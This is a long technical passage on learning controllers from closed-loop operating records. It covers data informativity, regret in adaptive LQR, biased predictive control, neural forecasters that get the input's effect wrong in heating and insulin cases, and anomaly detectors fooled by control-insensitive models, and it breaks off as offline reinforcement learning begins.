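Persistent excitation is enough for designing a controller from data. Schoellig and colleagues recount how researchers came to study whether it is also necessary. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) showed that the answer depends on what the controller has to achieve.

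They call data informative for a control goal if one controller achieves the goal for every model that fits the data. It has to be the same controller for every model because the engineer cannot tell which model is the real one. Take a plant with one state x and input u, whose next state is ax + bu. Suppose the only record has a state of 0, an input of 1 and a next state of 1. Then b must be 1, but a could be anything. Each model that fits is easy to stabilise by itself, but no feedback gain k stabilises the plant for both a = 1 and a = −1.

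For state feedback, u = Kx, they found an exact condition. Put the recorded states in the columns of a matrix X, the inputs in U, and the states one step later in X₊. Without noise, every fitting model satisfies X₊ = AX + BU. Now let X† be a right inverse of X, a matrix for which XX† = I. One exists whenever the recorded states span all n dimensions. Multiplying by it gives

X₊X† = A + BUX†.

If the new controller uses the gain K = UX†, the right-hand side is A + BK, which governs the plant under that controller. The left-hand side contains only data, so every model that fits the data predicts the same behavior under this controller. The engineer can therefore check whether deviations die out without needing to know A or B.

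Conversely, a gain that stabilises every model that fits the data must have this form. If two such models predict different plant behaviour under the new gain, models further along the line through them differ by more, and far enough out the plant becomes unstable.

One of their examples is an unstable plant with two states and one input, recorded for only two steps. The records leave two numbers in the dynamics completely free, yet the rule u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ stabilises every model that fits the data, and it is the only gain that does. The recorded inputs already followed this rule, since the input was −1 at both recorded states, (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and the rule gives −1 for both.

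That is harmless in a two-step experiment where someone chose the inputs freely. In an archive it is a severe limit. If the incumbent controller used u = K₀x throughout, then U = K₀X, and

K = UX† = K₀XX† = K₀.

If one fixed feedback gain determined every input in the records, they can be used to certify only that gain, however many years they cover. This is still true when the plant is subject to bounded disturbances, because models that agree under that gain but differ under others have identical prediction errors throughout the log.

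Operating records are more useful where the inputs departed from the existing controller's rule. If U = K₀X + E, where E holds the departures, then the certified gains are K = K₀ + EX†, so they can differ from the incumbent's only in the inputs that varied independently. In the room with the vent, E is zero in the heater's row, so the records support a new rule for the vent but no change to the heater's. The records also give A + BK for each certified gain, so the engineer can calculate its running cost and compare it with the incumbent's.

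#### What outside knowledge adds

The limit is so strict partly because the definition admits every model that fits, including absurd ones. In the heater log without the vent, the fitting models are a = 0.9 + 0.8t and b = 0.5 + t for any number t. Changing the gain from −0.8 to −0.79 destabilises only models with |t| of about 50 or more, in which one unit of power changes the temperature by about 50 degrees. If the engineer knows from the heater's rating that b lies between 0 and 2, every gain between −1.55 and −0.55 stabilises all the remaining models. This rough bound expands the single certified gain to a wide range, but it does not show which gain in that range is best.

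*Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) shows that if B, the input's effect, is known exactly, the certified gains become K = UX† + T, where the engineer may choose any T that leaves the plant stable. For the heater, however, this amounts to identifying the whole plant, since knowing b also determines a.

Less specific prior knowledge may not help. In *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability*, Shakouri, van Waarde and colleagues (2025) proved that knowing the plant is controllable never makes stabilisation possible from data that were insufficient without that knowledge. Knowing only that the plant is stabilisable, meaning that some controller can stabilise it, sometimes helps. In their example, one state stayed at zero throughout the records and the input cannot affect it, so the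 plant can be stabilisable only if that state settles by itself. Knowing that the plant is stabilisable does not help with the heater log, because every model on the line is already stabilisable.

### Why the best controller is harder to find

An owner paying for a learned controller wants lower costs as well as stability. The standard formulation is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. van Waarde and colleagues proved that data are sufficient to find the LQR controller only if they identify the whole plant, except in a degenerate case where the best input is always zero. Their result applies to linear models with no known structure. Finding the optimum requires comparing the incumbent's rule with all the alternatives, and that comparison depends on parts of the dynamics that data recorded under the incumbent's rule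 don't reveal.

A controller can learn as it runs by estimating the dynamics, applying the gain that would be optimal if the estimate were true, and updating the estimate with the new data. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. A wrong estimate can go uncorrected, because the gain it leads to can produce data that agree perfectly with that estimate.

Suppose heating is expensive and the owner wants to minimise the average of x² + 5u². For the real room, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the best gain is about −0.25. Suppose also that the adaptive controller starts from the estimate a = 1.643 and b = 1.429. In this false model, the heater is almost three times as strong as the real one, and an unheated room drifts away from its target. The best gain for the false model is −0.8. With this gain, each deviation halves at the next step in the real room, as the false model predicts. The average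 of x² + 5u² also matches the model's prediction, though it is 70 per cent higher than it would be with the best gain for the real room. Random errors in the estimates will shift the gain a little and provide some excitation, but this fades as the estimates settle.

*On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2018) states that under a fixed linear rule u = Kx, one can learn at most the combination A + BK from the states. This holds even when K is optimal, so records from a plant already running under its best possible controller cannot show that the controller is the best. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces the point to a geometric argument by Polderman in 1986, which showed that in LQR one must identify the true parameters to be sure of the optimal rule.

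#### The price of finding out

Regret, the usual measure of performance lost to learning, is the total extra control cost over T steps compared with a controller that knew the plant from the start. A rough calculation shows how it grows with T. Suppose the controller adds random variation of variance s to its input. This variation adds regret proportional to Ts. The information it yields about the hidden part of the dynamics also grows as Ts, so the squared error in the gain shrinks as 1/(Ts), and using a slightly wrong gain for T steps adds regret of about T/(Ts) = 1/s. Ignoring constant factors, the total is Ts + 1/s, which has a minimum of 2√T at s = 1/√T.

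If the optimal controller is informative by itself, no added variation is needed. The squared error after t steps is then about 1/t, and the total over T steps grows only as log T. Over a year of 15-minute steps, √T is about 187 and log T is about 10.5, a large difference if we ignore constant factors.

Faradonbeh and colleagues proved that regret is of the same order as the sum of the squared differences between the inputs used and those the optimal gain would have chosen, plus a term for the final state. They achieved nearly the √T rate by randomising the estimates. Later work, summarised by Wang and colleagues, showed that logarithmic regret is impossible in general when both A and B are unknown. It is possible if B is known, or if A is known and the optimal rule uses all the inputs in independent ways. Wang and colleagues extended the upper bounds to nonlinear plants, where regret is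 roughly logarithmic if running the optimal policy reveals the unknown parameters and grows as √T otherwise. Their algorithm also needs a starting policy that can identify the plant, which an existing controller with a fixed gain cannot do.

When regret grows like √T, the average regret per step still shrinks towards zero, so learning can still succeed. But the plant has to tolerate deliberate disturbance for as long as the controller is improving, and safety limits may rule that out.

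#### When the hidden part does not matter

A better controller can sometimes be justified without identifying the whole plant. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, asks whether changes to the plant that are undetectable under optimal feedback would change the optimal gain. If they would not, to first order, the plant has controller identifiability, and not knowing about those changes does little harm.

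Liu gives a pair of examples around one nominal plant, whose optimal rule is u = −0.3x₁. In the harmful one, the first state follows

x₁ → (0.6 + 0.3s)x₁ + (1 + s)u

for an unknown s. Under the optimal rule this is 0.3x₁ whatever s is, so the data contain no trace of it, but the size of the best gain changes by about 0.15s. The heater is a case of this kind. In the harmless example, s affects only a second state, which follows x₂ → s(0.3x₁ + u). That state moves only when the input departs from the rule, and any movement adds cost. There is no reason to depart from the rule, so the best gain is the same for every s.

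Liu proves that this distinction determines how fast regret grows near a known nominal model. With controller identifiability, worst-case regret is logarithmic, or bounded if the optimal gain does not depend to first order on the unknown parameters. Without it, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √T under any method. The theorem applies to linear plants with fully measured states and assumes a range of uncertainty that narrows as T grows.

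Liu shows that if a plant's state matrix A is invertible, controller identifiability holds only when optimal feedback already identifies the plant, apart from redundant parameters. Sampling a linear physical process at regular intervals gives an invertible A unless the model includes a pure delay, so for most rooms and tanks it will rarely be possible to identify the optimal controller without identifying the plant. Knowing the plant's structure can help. An engineer who knows how most of the coefficients depend on a few unknown quantities may find that nothing relevant is hidden, and can check this on paper before disturbing the plant. But the check needs a decent nominal model, which an archive recorded under a fixed rule does not supply.

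#### When sensors miss part of the state

All of this assumes that sensors measure the whole state. When they miss part of it, such as the heat in the room's walls, a controller has to estimate the missing states from past measurements. Van Waarde and colleagues found that even designing a controller of this type that only stabilises the plant requires data that fully identify it, provided that the recorded inputs were not copies or combinations of one another.

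The optimal version of this problem, with random noise, is linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the extra cost of any stabilising linear controller learned from a fixed dataset. The bound depends on how sharply the cost rises when the design uses slightly wrong parameters, and on how much information the dataset holds about those parameters. A plant whose cost is a hundred times as sensitive to such errors needs roughly a hundred times as much data of the same kind. The bound applies to every algorithm, so feeding the policy a longer history of measurements, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, does not avoid it.

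Doyle's classic counterexample showed that for some plants, LQG controllers can be arbitrarily fragile to model errors, although LQR with full measurements has some built-in robustness. Lee and colleagues show that variants of this example, and plants that first respond to an input in the wrong direction, can require very large datasets. They advise aiming experiments at the parameters that matter most for the task and considering changes to the plant's design. Neither option is available for data already in an archive.

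### Predictive control directly from closed-loop records

Data-driven predictive control applies the fundamental lemma. At each step, it searches for weighted sums of recorded windows that match the recent past and selects the one with the best predicted future. With noisy data, this amounts to fitting a predictor that covers the whole planning horizon at once, and the fit is biased if the data were recorded under feedback.

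The bias comes from the length of the window. Predicting one step ahead avoids it for the same reason as in the direct method, as long as the controller does not react within the same step. Over a longer window, a draught at 10:00 makes the thermostat raise the power at 10:15 and still affects the temperature at 10:30. A predictor fitted to the whole window at once attributes part of the draught's effect to the heater.

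*Closed-loop Data-Enabled Predictive Control and its equivalence with Closed-loop Subspace Predictive Control* (2024) corrects this bias with instrumental variables, which are signals related to the inputs but not to the noise. Earlier measurements and inputs up to the present can serve as instruments, and the predictions then become accurate as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the data vary enough in every relevant direction, so the method removes the bias but cannot make up for data that vary too little. *Data-Driven Predictive Control Using Closed-Loop Data* (2023) instead builds the instrument from the known control law. If the thermostat follows u = 0.8(r − x), then u + 0.8x equals 0.8r, which depends only on the setpoint. Like the indirect method, this works best if the setpoint changed for reasons unrelated to the disturbances, although a controller with memory leaves some usable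 variation even if the setpoint never changed.

A simpler correction is to prevent later inputs from being used to predict earlier outputs. The two are correlated in closed-loop records because the controller reacts to recent outputs, but that correlation is useless for choosing inputs. *Causality-Informed Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Sader, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this correction on a detailed simulation of an industrial furnace that heats crude oil. The controller sets the flows of gas and air to regulate the oil's outlet temperature and the oxygen left in the flue gas. The data were 2,000 samples, taken every three minutes over about 100 hours of operation under a roughly tuned PI controller.

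| Method | Mean squared temperature error | Mean squared oxygen error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictor | 0.0235 | 0.0527 |
| Partial correction, in segments | 0.0325 | 0.0819 |
| No backward links | 0.0123 | 0.0183 |
| No backward links, then relaxed with a penalty | 0.0123 | 0.0148 |

Removing the backward links roughly halved the temperature error and cut the oxygen error by about two thirds. Not all of this improvement comes from correcting for feedback, because the same change also cut the temperature error from 0.2076 to 0.0199 in a separate test with data recorded without feedback. The error fell in that test mainly because a predictor with fewer free coefficients fits less of the noise. Some feedback bias also remains after the links are removed, since an input late in the window still carries the effect of earlier noise forward.

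Sader and colleagues compared versions of the predictive controller with one another and not with the PI controller that had produced the data, so the errors do not show an improvement over it. Their records were also more informative than most archives because, while collecting them, they moved the temperature setpoint between 360 and 366 °C and the oxygen setpoint between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent to make the inputs vary enough.

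## How can a model predict the records well and still be wrong about control?

The heater examples had only two unknown coefficients, so we could work out by hand which combinations matched the records. Engineers now often fit neural networks with thousands or millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can list all the combinations of weights that match the records.

Suppose the existing controller sets the heater by a fixed rule u = κ(x), where x is everything logged up to that moment. Adding the term c(u − κ(x)) to the prediction of a model that predicts the next temperature well leaves its training and test errors unchanged for any value of c, because the term is zero in every row of the log. But it changes the model's predicted response to the heater by exactly c. Training a network flexible enough to represent all these models can produce any of them, depending on the starting weights,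 the architecture and the training settings.

In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025) used data from a student office in Syracuse, New York, to train a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of neural network for time series. The network predicted the office's temperature over the next 24 hours, with an average error of 0.38 °C over two weeks of August. But in one example, switching its input from 4 kW of heating to 4 kW of cooling did not change the predicted temperature. During training, the prediction error settled while the error in the model's response to heating and cooling kept fluctuating. Some of their networks responded in the right direction, but only with what they call a "lucky" set of training parameters.

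Real records usually contain a little excitation, so a model with the wrong response to the input does have a larger error in the test, but the increase can be tiny. In the room from the earlier examples, the temperature follows xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + 0.5uₖ + wₖ and the thermostat applies u = −0.8x. Suppose the disturbance w has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and someone adds random changes to the heater's power with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. About a fifth of the variance in the power is then random, which is a lot for an archive. The true model has a typical one-step error of 0.100 °C. A model that ignores the heater has an error of 0.103 °C, and one that has the right size for the heater's effect but the wrong sign has an error of 0.112 °C.

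In general, an error of c in the heater's coefficient adds c²s² to the mean squared error, where s² is the variance of the excitation. A slightly better description of the weather or the occupants can offset a difference of 3 per cent, so an analyst who picks the model with the lowest test error may pick one that ignores the heater. Giving the network a longer history can make this more likely, because it can then reconstruct the incumbent's input from the other measurements, and including the input itself improves its predictions less.

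### Insulin that appears to raise blood glucose

Some of the clearest evidence that a model can get the sign of an effect wrong comes from medicine. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin to lower their blood glucose, and carbohydrates in food raise it. They take most injections with meals, in doses nearly proportional to the carbohydrates, so the patient and the dosing rule together act as the existing controller. In the records, glucose therefore regularly rises just after an injection.

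Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two LSTMs on six weeks of one patient's records and tested them on ten later days. One network received the glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data directly. The other had a fixed layer in front of it, designed to help it separate the effects of insulin and carbohydrates. Their typical errors in predicting glucose thirty minutes ahead were 21.43 and 21.67 mg/dl, so the first network did slightly better on the usual test. But an analysis of how much each input contributed to the predictions showed that insulin raised the predicted glucose in the first network and mostly lowered it in the second.

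The software then used each network to recommend extra insulin after meals, trying different doses and choosing the one that brought the predicted glucose closest to a target. With the first network, it never recommended any. With the second, the time spent in the healthy range rose from 60.9 to 80.7 per cent in a simulated replay. The replay covered only five after-meal periods from one patient, but the mechanism is clear. The first network wrongly predicted that insulin would raise glucose, so the software could have lowered the prediction only by removing insulin from the body, which is impossible. If the predicted glucose had been below the target, the software could have recommended insulin to raise it.

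Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences on a larger scale in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, using ten simulated adults who followed a standard dosing rule for 100 days. The rule divides the carbohydrates in a meal by a patient-specific ratio and adds a correction if glucose is above 150 mg/dl. They included errors of up to 20 per cent in the carbohydrate estimates and up to 15 minutes in the timing, so the records had some excitation. They compared an LSTM with the forecaster from Loop, an open-source insulin-dosing system that models the effects of insulin and carbohydrates separately.

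The LSTM predicted the records much better than Loop did, with a typical error of 11.57 mg/dl for forecasts 30 minutes ahead, against 18.46 for Loop. A controller then used each model to compare 50 random doses at every meal, and gave the dose with the best forecast. The simulated patients spent less time in the healthy range with the LSTM (77.14 per cent) than with Loop (86.20 per cent), and had more episodes of dangerously low glucose.

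During planning, the LSTM's forecasts were much less accurate for combinations of food and insulin that the dosing rule could not have produced. Four hours ahead, its error was 62.83 mg/dl for those combinations and 22.73 for the ones the rule could have produced. Loop's errors were 50.40 and 48.69, respectively. A test on held-out records includes only combinations the rule could have produced, but the controller chose its doses from both groups.

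### A measure of the response alone

In a simulator, an engineer can run the same day twice with different inputs and see the input's effect. Amria and colleagues used this to study heating in 191 simulated houses with heat pumps, based on building data from seven European countries. They used time-series foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many kinds of time series. Such a model forecasts a new series from a stretch of its recent history, called the context, without retraining. This appeals to building owners because nobody would have to build a separate model for each house.

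The main model, Chronos-2, predicts the room temperature over the next 24 hours using the context, the weather forecast and a planned sequence of water temperatures from the heat pump. Amria and colleagues compared it with other foundation models and with a linear model fitted to the same context.

Each test case kept the house, its initial state, the context and the weather fixed and varied only the planned water temperature. One plan was the existing controller's. Four others shifted it up or down by 2 or 6 °C throughout, and two added or subtracted a random pattern of 6 °C steps. The simulator computed the true room temperature under each plan, and the model forecast it.

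At each time step, they subtracted the average over the seven plans, separately for the true temperatures and the forecasts. The remaining deviations, Δy for the simulator and Δŷ for the model, come only from the differences in the input. The response gain is

gain = Σ Δŷ Δy / Σ (Δy)²,

summed over all cases, plans and time steps. A gain of 1 means that the predicted response has the right size, and 0 means that it has no component in the direction of the true response. A negative gain means that it points the wrong way. If one plan would leave the room 1 °C warmer than average and another 1 °C cooler, and the model predicts deviations of 0.3 °C in the right directions, the gain is 0.3. An error of 2 °C common to all the forecasts would not affect it. A gain of 1 is therefore necessary for good planning but does not guarantee it, since the forecasts can also contain errors unrelated to the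 true response.

#### Ordinary and excited contexts

The existing controller in these houses was a predictive controller with an accurate model. Given 21 days of its ordinary operation as context, Chronos-2 forecast the room temperature closely, but its forecast did not change when the planned water temperature changed by 6 °C. The linear model recovered a significant part of the response from the same 21 days, so the records did contain some information about the heating. Amria and colleagues expected the linear model to do well because its form is very close to the simulator's true dynamics, whereas Chronos-2 can represent a far wider range of relationships, which gives it more ways to fit the same data.

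They then replaced the context with data in which the water temperature followed random steps, each lasting one to six hours, with amplitudes of 1.5, 6 or 24 °C. The gain now rose with both step amplitude and context length, but it came close to 1 only with the largest steps and the full 21 days of data, conditions that few households would tolerate.

Extending the context from one day to 21 days of ordinary operation, without excitation, reduced the foundation models' forecast errors but did not change their gains. Forecasts of ordinary operation were less accurate when the context came from an excited house. Choosing the context by forecast accuracy would therefore tend to favor the one with less information about control. The linear model had the highest gain in most settings, and Chronos-2 matched it only with the strongest excitation and the longest context. But the linear model was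 unreliable with short contexts, which gave it too little data to fit.

#### Training on other houses

Amria and colleagues also fine-tuned Chronos-2 by training it further on simulated data from 131 other houses. One version used data from the ordinary controller and another used excited data. Both raised the gain, mostly when the context was short, and the excited data helped more. They separately gave the model running averages of the water temperature over 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours, which make the accumulated effect of heating easier to detect. With both changes, Chronos-2 recovered a substantial part of the response from one day of context, even with little or no excitation.

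But without excitation in the new house, the gain stayed well below 1 and did not improve with a longer context. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model how a typical house responds, but the model could learn how the new house differs only from variation in that house's own heating.

The one real house tested was in Trondheim, Norway, where the house's own controller ran the heat pump for all 131 days of records. Chronos-2 forecast the house's temperature better than the linear model did. When the planned water temperature was shifted by 6 °C, both models' forecasts changed little with a short context but much more with a longer one. The house was never run a second time with the shifted temperature, so nobody knows whether the forecasts changed by the right amount.

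#### Seventeen houses under control

Finally, the models controlled 17 simulated houses, none of them used in training, for two days each. The score was the energy used in kilowatt-hours plus ten times a penalty for leaving the comfort range, so lower is better. In the table, "ordinary" and "excited" describe the context at the start. The first row gives the linear model's score, and the other rows give the average difference from it, with standard errors.

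| Model | Ordinary, 2-day context | Ordinary, 5-day context | Excited, 2-day context | Excited, 5-day context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (score) | 364.8 | 178.8 | 500.2 | 162.2 |
| Chronos-2 | −141.0 ± 60.7 | +138.7 ± 58.1 | −291.2 ± 124.4 | +64.1 ± 32.8 |
| Chronos-2 with running averages | −216.3 ± 78.9 | −14.8 ± 12.1 | −356.0 ± 120.7 | −4.3 ± 7.3 |
| Fine-tuned | −193.4 ± 70.6 | −4.2 ± 16.3 | −328.6 ± 120.9 | −16.8 ± 7.5 |
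| Fine-tuned with running averages | −223.8 ± 81.6 | −33.0 ± 14.5 | −362.2 ± 121.0 | −15.8 ± 8.2 |

Chronos-2 had a large advantage over the linear model only with two days of context, when the linear model had too little data and controlled badly. With five days, the linear model improved greatly and did better than unmodified Chronos-2. Chronos-2 with both changes scored between 138 and 146 in all four columns, calculated by adding its differences to the linear model's scores. This consistency is an advantage, but its margin over a properly fitted linear model was small.

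Starting from an ordinary context did surprisingly little harm, given how low the gains had been. Amria and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the planner's own choices entered the context as it ran and supplied the missing excitation. This explanation would fit the poor result for unmodified Chronos-2 with an ordinary five-day context, because two days of operation replace all of a two-day context but less than half of a five-day one. The planner also had to stay within 5 °C of the range of a reference controller's inputs, which limited the harm a wrong response could do. Amria and colleagues say that these runs establish no direct relationship between response gain and control performance.

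#### When the model cannot use the excitation

Some foundation models would get the response wrong whatever context they were given. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) tested three of them on simulated systems with strongly excited contexts, where the exact effect of every input change was known. By default, two of the models, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, use a future input only to adjust the forecast for the same moment, so they cannot represent the effect of a heater, which acts over hours. Their predictions of the effect of a changed input were about as wrong as predicting no effect.

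Chronos-2 used the history of the input, and the effects it predicted had the right direction but only 0.33 to 0.80 of the true size. On a simple oscillator, its error was still 0.57 after 8,192 samples, where an error of 1 is equivalent to predicting no effect. A standard linear model reached an error of 0.02 with 256 samples from the same records. A plant operator who paid for an experiment would lose most of its value by using a model like Chronos-2 to analyze the data.

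### Unfamiliar actions that look familiar

A common safeguard is a detector that compares each proposed action and its predicted result with the training data. If they look too unfamiliar, the controller rejects the action. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* that control insensitivity can make such a detector ineffective. A model is control-insensitive when it predicts a much weaker response to the input than the real one.

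Their main example is a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers around a round obstacle. They trained a model on images from trips without collisions. The data contain plenty of images close to the obstacle, but only with the steering commands that avoided it, because any other command there would have caused a crash and removed the trip from the dataset. Steering turns the vehicle just as fast near the obstacle as anywhere else, but the model predicted only a weak response to steering there.

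If the model predicts nearly the same next state for every steering command, its prediction for a command that turns the vehicle into the obstacle resembles the safe trips. A detector that measures the distance from the prediction to the training data does not flag it. When Yu and colleagues moved the steering progressively further from the recorded commands, the average score of such a detector stayed below its alarm threshold. Another detector used disagreement among ten networks as a warning, but the networks sometimes disagreed less as the steering moved further from the data, since they could make the same mistake. Penalties based on model uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning often rely on this kind of disagreement.

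#### A condition for certain failure

Yu and colleagues state the problem as a proposition. Let u* be a recorded control input in some state, and let u be another input at distance d from it. Suppose that, for every allowed input within a distance r of u*:

- the true next state changes by at least m·d;
- the model's predicted next state changes by at most L·d, where L is smaller than m;
- the detector's score changes by at most K times the change in the predicted state.

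Let ε₀ be the model's error at u*, and let γ be the margin by which the score at u* lies below the alarm threshold. Then for any error size E, the detector accepts every allowed input with

(E + ε₀)/(m − L) < d ≤ min{r, γ/(KL)},

even though the model's error there is larger than E.

In the proof, moving the input a distance d from its recorded value raises the score by at most KLd, so no alarm sounds if KLd is at most γ. The true state moves by at least md and the prediction by at most Ld, so the error is at least (m − L)d − ε₀, which exceeds E once d passes the lower limit.

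Suppose m = 1, L = 0.2, K = 1, ε₀ = 0.05, γ = 0.3 and r = 2, and an error is serious if it exceeds E = 0.35. The detector then accepts every allowed input between 0.5 and 1.5 units from the recorded one, although the model's predictions for all these inputs are seriously wrong. At 1.5 units, the error is at least 1.15. If the model were more responsive, with L = 0.8, the lower limit would be 2 and the upper limit 0.375, so no input could satisfy both limits. The proposition would no longer guarantee a failure, but the detector could still fail for other reasons.

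A low error at the recorded input does not help here, because a smaller ε₀ widens the range of guaranteed failures. The usual calibration does not help either. It sets the threshold so that the detector accepts at least, for example, 90 per cent of familiar cases, but it does not guarantee how many unfamiliar ones the detector rejects. The basic result covers detectors that use only the predicted state. Yu and colleagues extend it to detectors that also use the control input, for which the range of guaranteed acceptance can be narrower. That is a reason to compare a proposed action directly with the actions recorded in similar states.

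#### Forcing the model to respond

Their remedy adds a penalty during training when the model's sensitivity to the control input falls below a target, but only where the training data are dense. To test it, they sent random steering commands to the simulated vehicle and to a real four-legged robot, with a filter that replaced any command the detector rejected. They trained the robot's model on 60 minutes of driving without collisions. The table gives the percentage of runs that stayed safe, out of 200 in simulation and 50 with the robot.

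| Detector | Vehicle, standard training | Vehicle, with penalty | Robot, standard training | Robot, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to training data | 60 | 80 | 24 | 38 |
| Learned score of how typical the transition is | 91 | 96 | 90 | 100 |
| Disagreement among networks | 38 | 44 | 15 | 75 |

Success improved in every row, although the choice of detector often mattered more than the penalty. The robot's disagreement-based filter also looked several steps ahead, so its results cannot be compared with the vehicle's. In another simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack. With a policy trained inside the model, the penalty reduced failures from 11.8 to 4.7 per cent, but the share of runs left unfinished rose from 1.3 to 5.3 per cent.

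The penalty makes the response larger without making it correct. It depends only on the size of the response, so a model that turned the vehicle the wrong way could satisfy it equally well. Yu and colleagues say they aim to detect unsupported actions and do not guarantee accurate predictions for arbitrary controls. The penalty's target also has to suit the task. When they raised the target from 8 to 12 in the block task, failures rose to 12.8 per cent, more than with no penalty. To choose the target well without such trials, a designer would already need some idea of how strongly the system responds.

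### Knowing the sign

Engineers often know roughly how an action affects a system, for example that heating warms a room and that opening an outlet valve lowers the level in a tank. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to put such knowledge into a model: building it into the model's structure, adding a penalty for violating it, and imposing it as a strict constraint during fitting.

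Jiang and colleagues compared versions of all three in the Syracuse office. They divided a network into separate modules for heating and cooling, for other influences such as weather and people, and for how the room's temperature responds to heat. In some versions, they restricted the weights so that more heat could never lower the predicted temperature. They tested each model with inputs ranging from 4 kW of cooling to 4 kW of heating and added up every change in predicted temperature that went in the wrong direction.

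The strict constraint eliminated these violations with seven to 300 days of training data. It reduced accuracy only slightly, with an average error of 0.41 °C in the August example against 0.38 °C for the unconstrained LSTM. The LSTM's violations got worse with more data. Jiang and colleagues think this was because the wider range of weather made it harder for the network to separate the effects of its inputs. Without the constraint, the modular structure did harm with only seven days of data but helped with more than 30.

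The penalty they tried usually made the responses worse. It pushed the model to match step-to-step changes in the recorded temperature, with the aim of capturing the effect of heating more sharply. But those changes come from the same records, in which the existing controller adjusted the heating to the conditions, so the penalty added no information about what heating does.

#### The right sign with the wrong size

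Jiang and colleagues concede that their test concerns "the sign of the control response rather than the exact magnitude". One of their unconstrained networks passed with no violations, yet its response looked unrealistic. Under their definition, even a model that ignored the heating would pass, because an unchanged temperature is not a change in the wrong direction.

In the heater log from the earlier sections, the pair a = 0.58 and b = 0.1 fits exactly as well as the true pair, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. It has the right sign and one fifth of the right size. A controller designed to bring this model to its target in one step uses u = −5.8x. In the real room that gives

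xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ − 2.9xₖ + wₖ = −2xₖ + wₖ,

so a room that is one degree too warm is two degrees too cold at the next step and four degrees too warm after that, until the heater reaches its limits. With this design, the real room becomes unstable whenever the model has less than a third of the heater's true strength. Overestimating the strength is safer here and leads to a more cautious controller. The typical fault of Chronos-2, a response that is too weak, is thus the dangerous one for a controller that acts forcefully on its model.

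A sign constraint also does not correct other errors in the model. When Jiang and colleagues used their constrained model to train a controller for the office, heat lamps had replaced the students whose body heat was reflected in the training data. The model overestimated the room's temperature, so the controller cooled the office unnecessarily.

Detailed physics can also supply the size of an input's effect. For three simulated nonlinear systems, Won fitted models that used the true equations and had only the parameters to estimate. Their error in predicting the effect of a new input was 0.00 to two decimal places. The best conventional methods without the equations had errors between 0.14 and 0.50, and including the fine-tuned Chronos-2 lowers the top of that range to 0.30. The data were well excited and the equations were exact, and most plants don't have both. With ordinary records, the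 benefit of physics depends on how many unknowns it leaves. In the heat exchanger described earlier, the energy balance left one unknown, and the records were enough to find it.

### Borrowing the response from similar plants

Where the physics is too complicated to write down, other plants may provide similar information. For the heater, the records fix a − 0.8b at 0.5. If measurements in comparable rooms show that a lies between 0.85 and 0.95, b must lie between about 0.44 and 0.56, and no experiment is needed in this room. This works only if the comparable rooms include ones like this one.

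Won tried a very broad version of this idea, fine-tuning Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on 3,000 simulated series from five kinds of physical system. The model's predicted effects were 0.33 to 0.80 times their true size before fine-tuning and 0.83 to 0.96 times afterward. On a system with friction, which the fine-tuning had left out, its error fell from 0.61 to 0.30, slightly below the best conventional method's error of 0.35.

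Results on measurements from real equipment were mixed. Conventional identification remained clearly better on three of four systems, but the fine-tuned model did better on a pair of connected water tanks. Fine-tuning raised the forecast error on Silverbox, a laboratory benchmark, from 0.544 to 0.629, while a plain linear model had an error of 0.077. Won attributes part of this problem to time scales outside the range in the simulated data, and training on a wider range lowered the Silverbox error to 0.443. The structure of the network may also matter. In *Control Foundation Models across Changing Block Diagrams* (2026), a network designed for control brought a system to rest, while a fine-tuned Chronos-2 that chose the inputs itself left large oscillations in the same system.

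A model trained on pooled data can also fail to learn how strongly each plant responds. Pagadala (2026), in *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, trained a network on 100 simulated groups of nerve cells whose firing rate a controller sets with light. Sensitivity to light varied between groups by a factor of up to 2.3. The light changed at random during training, which provided enough excitation, and the network received the last four inputs and outputs, from which it could in principle have inferred each group's sensitivity. Yet its predicted response varied far less between groups than the actual response did.

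Longer training improved the predictions but worsened the control. The one-step prediction error fell from between 1.61 and 1.85 Hz to about 1.4 Hz. On the most sensitive groups, the error in following a target rate rose from 2.6 to 4.5 Hz.

Pagadala's solution was to estimate how strongly each group responded to light, compared with the average, while the controller was running. With this number as an extra input, the network's error on the most sensitive groups fell to 1.3 Hz, and longer training now improved control too. In a linear model, adapting this number alone gave 87 per cent of the benefit of adapting all ten coefficients. With four times as much random noise in the cells, the share was only 24 per cent.

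## Do offline reinforcement learning methods overcome narrow data?

Engineers can rarely let a controller learn by trial and error on a running plant, so offline reinforcement learning trains only on recorded data. Like a planner, it tends to favour actions whose outcomes it overestimates. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) date the field's rapid growth from 2019, when researchers first described this problem clearly. Most methods since then try to limit the problem.

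### How optimisation finds the errors

Many reinforcement learning methods learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward by a factor γ, which is slightly below 1. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

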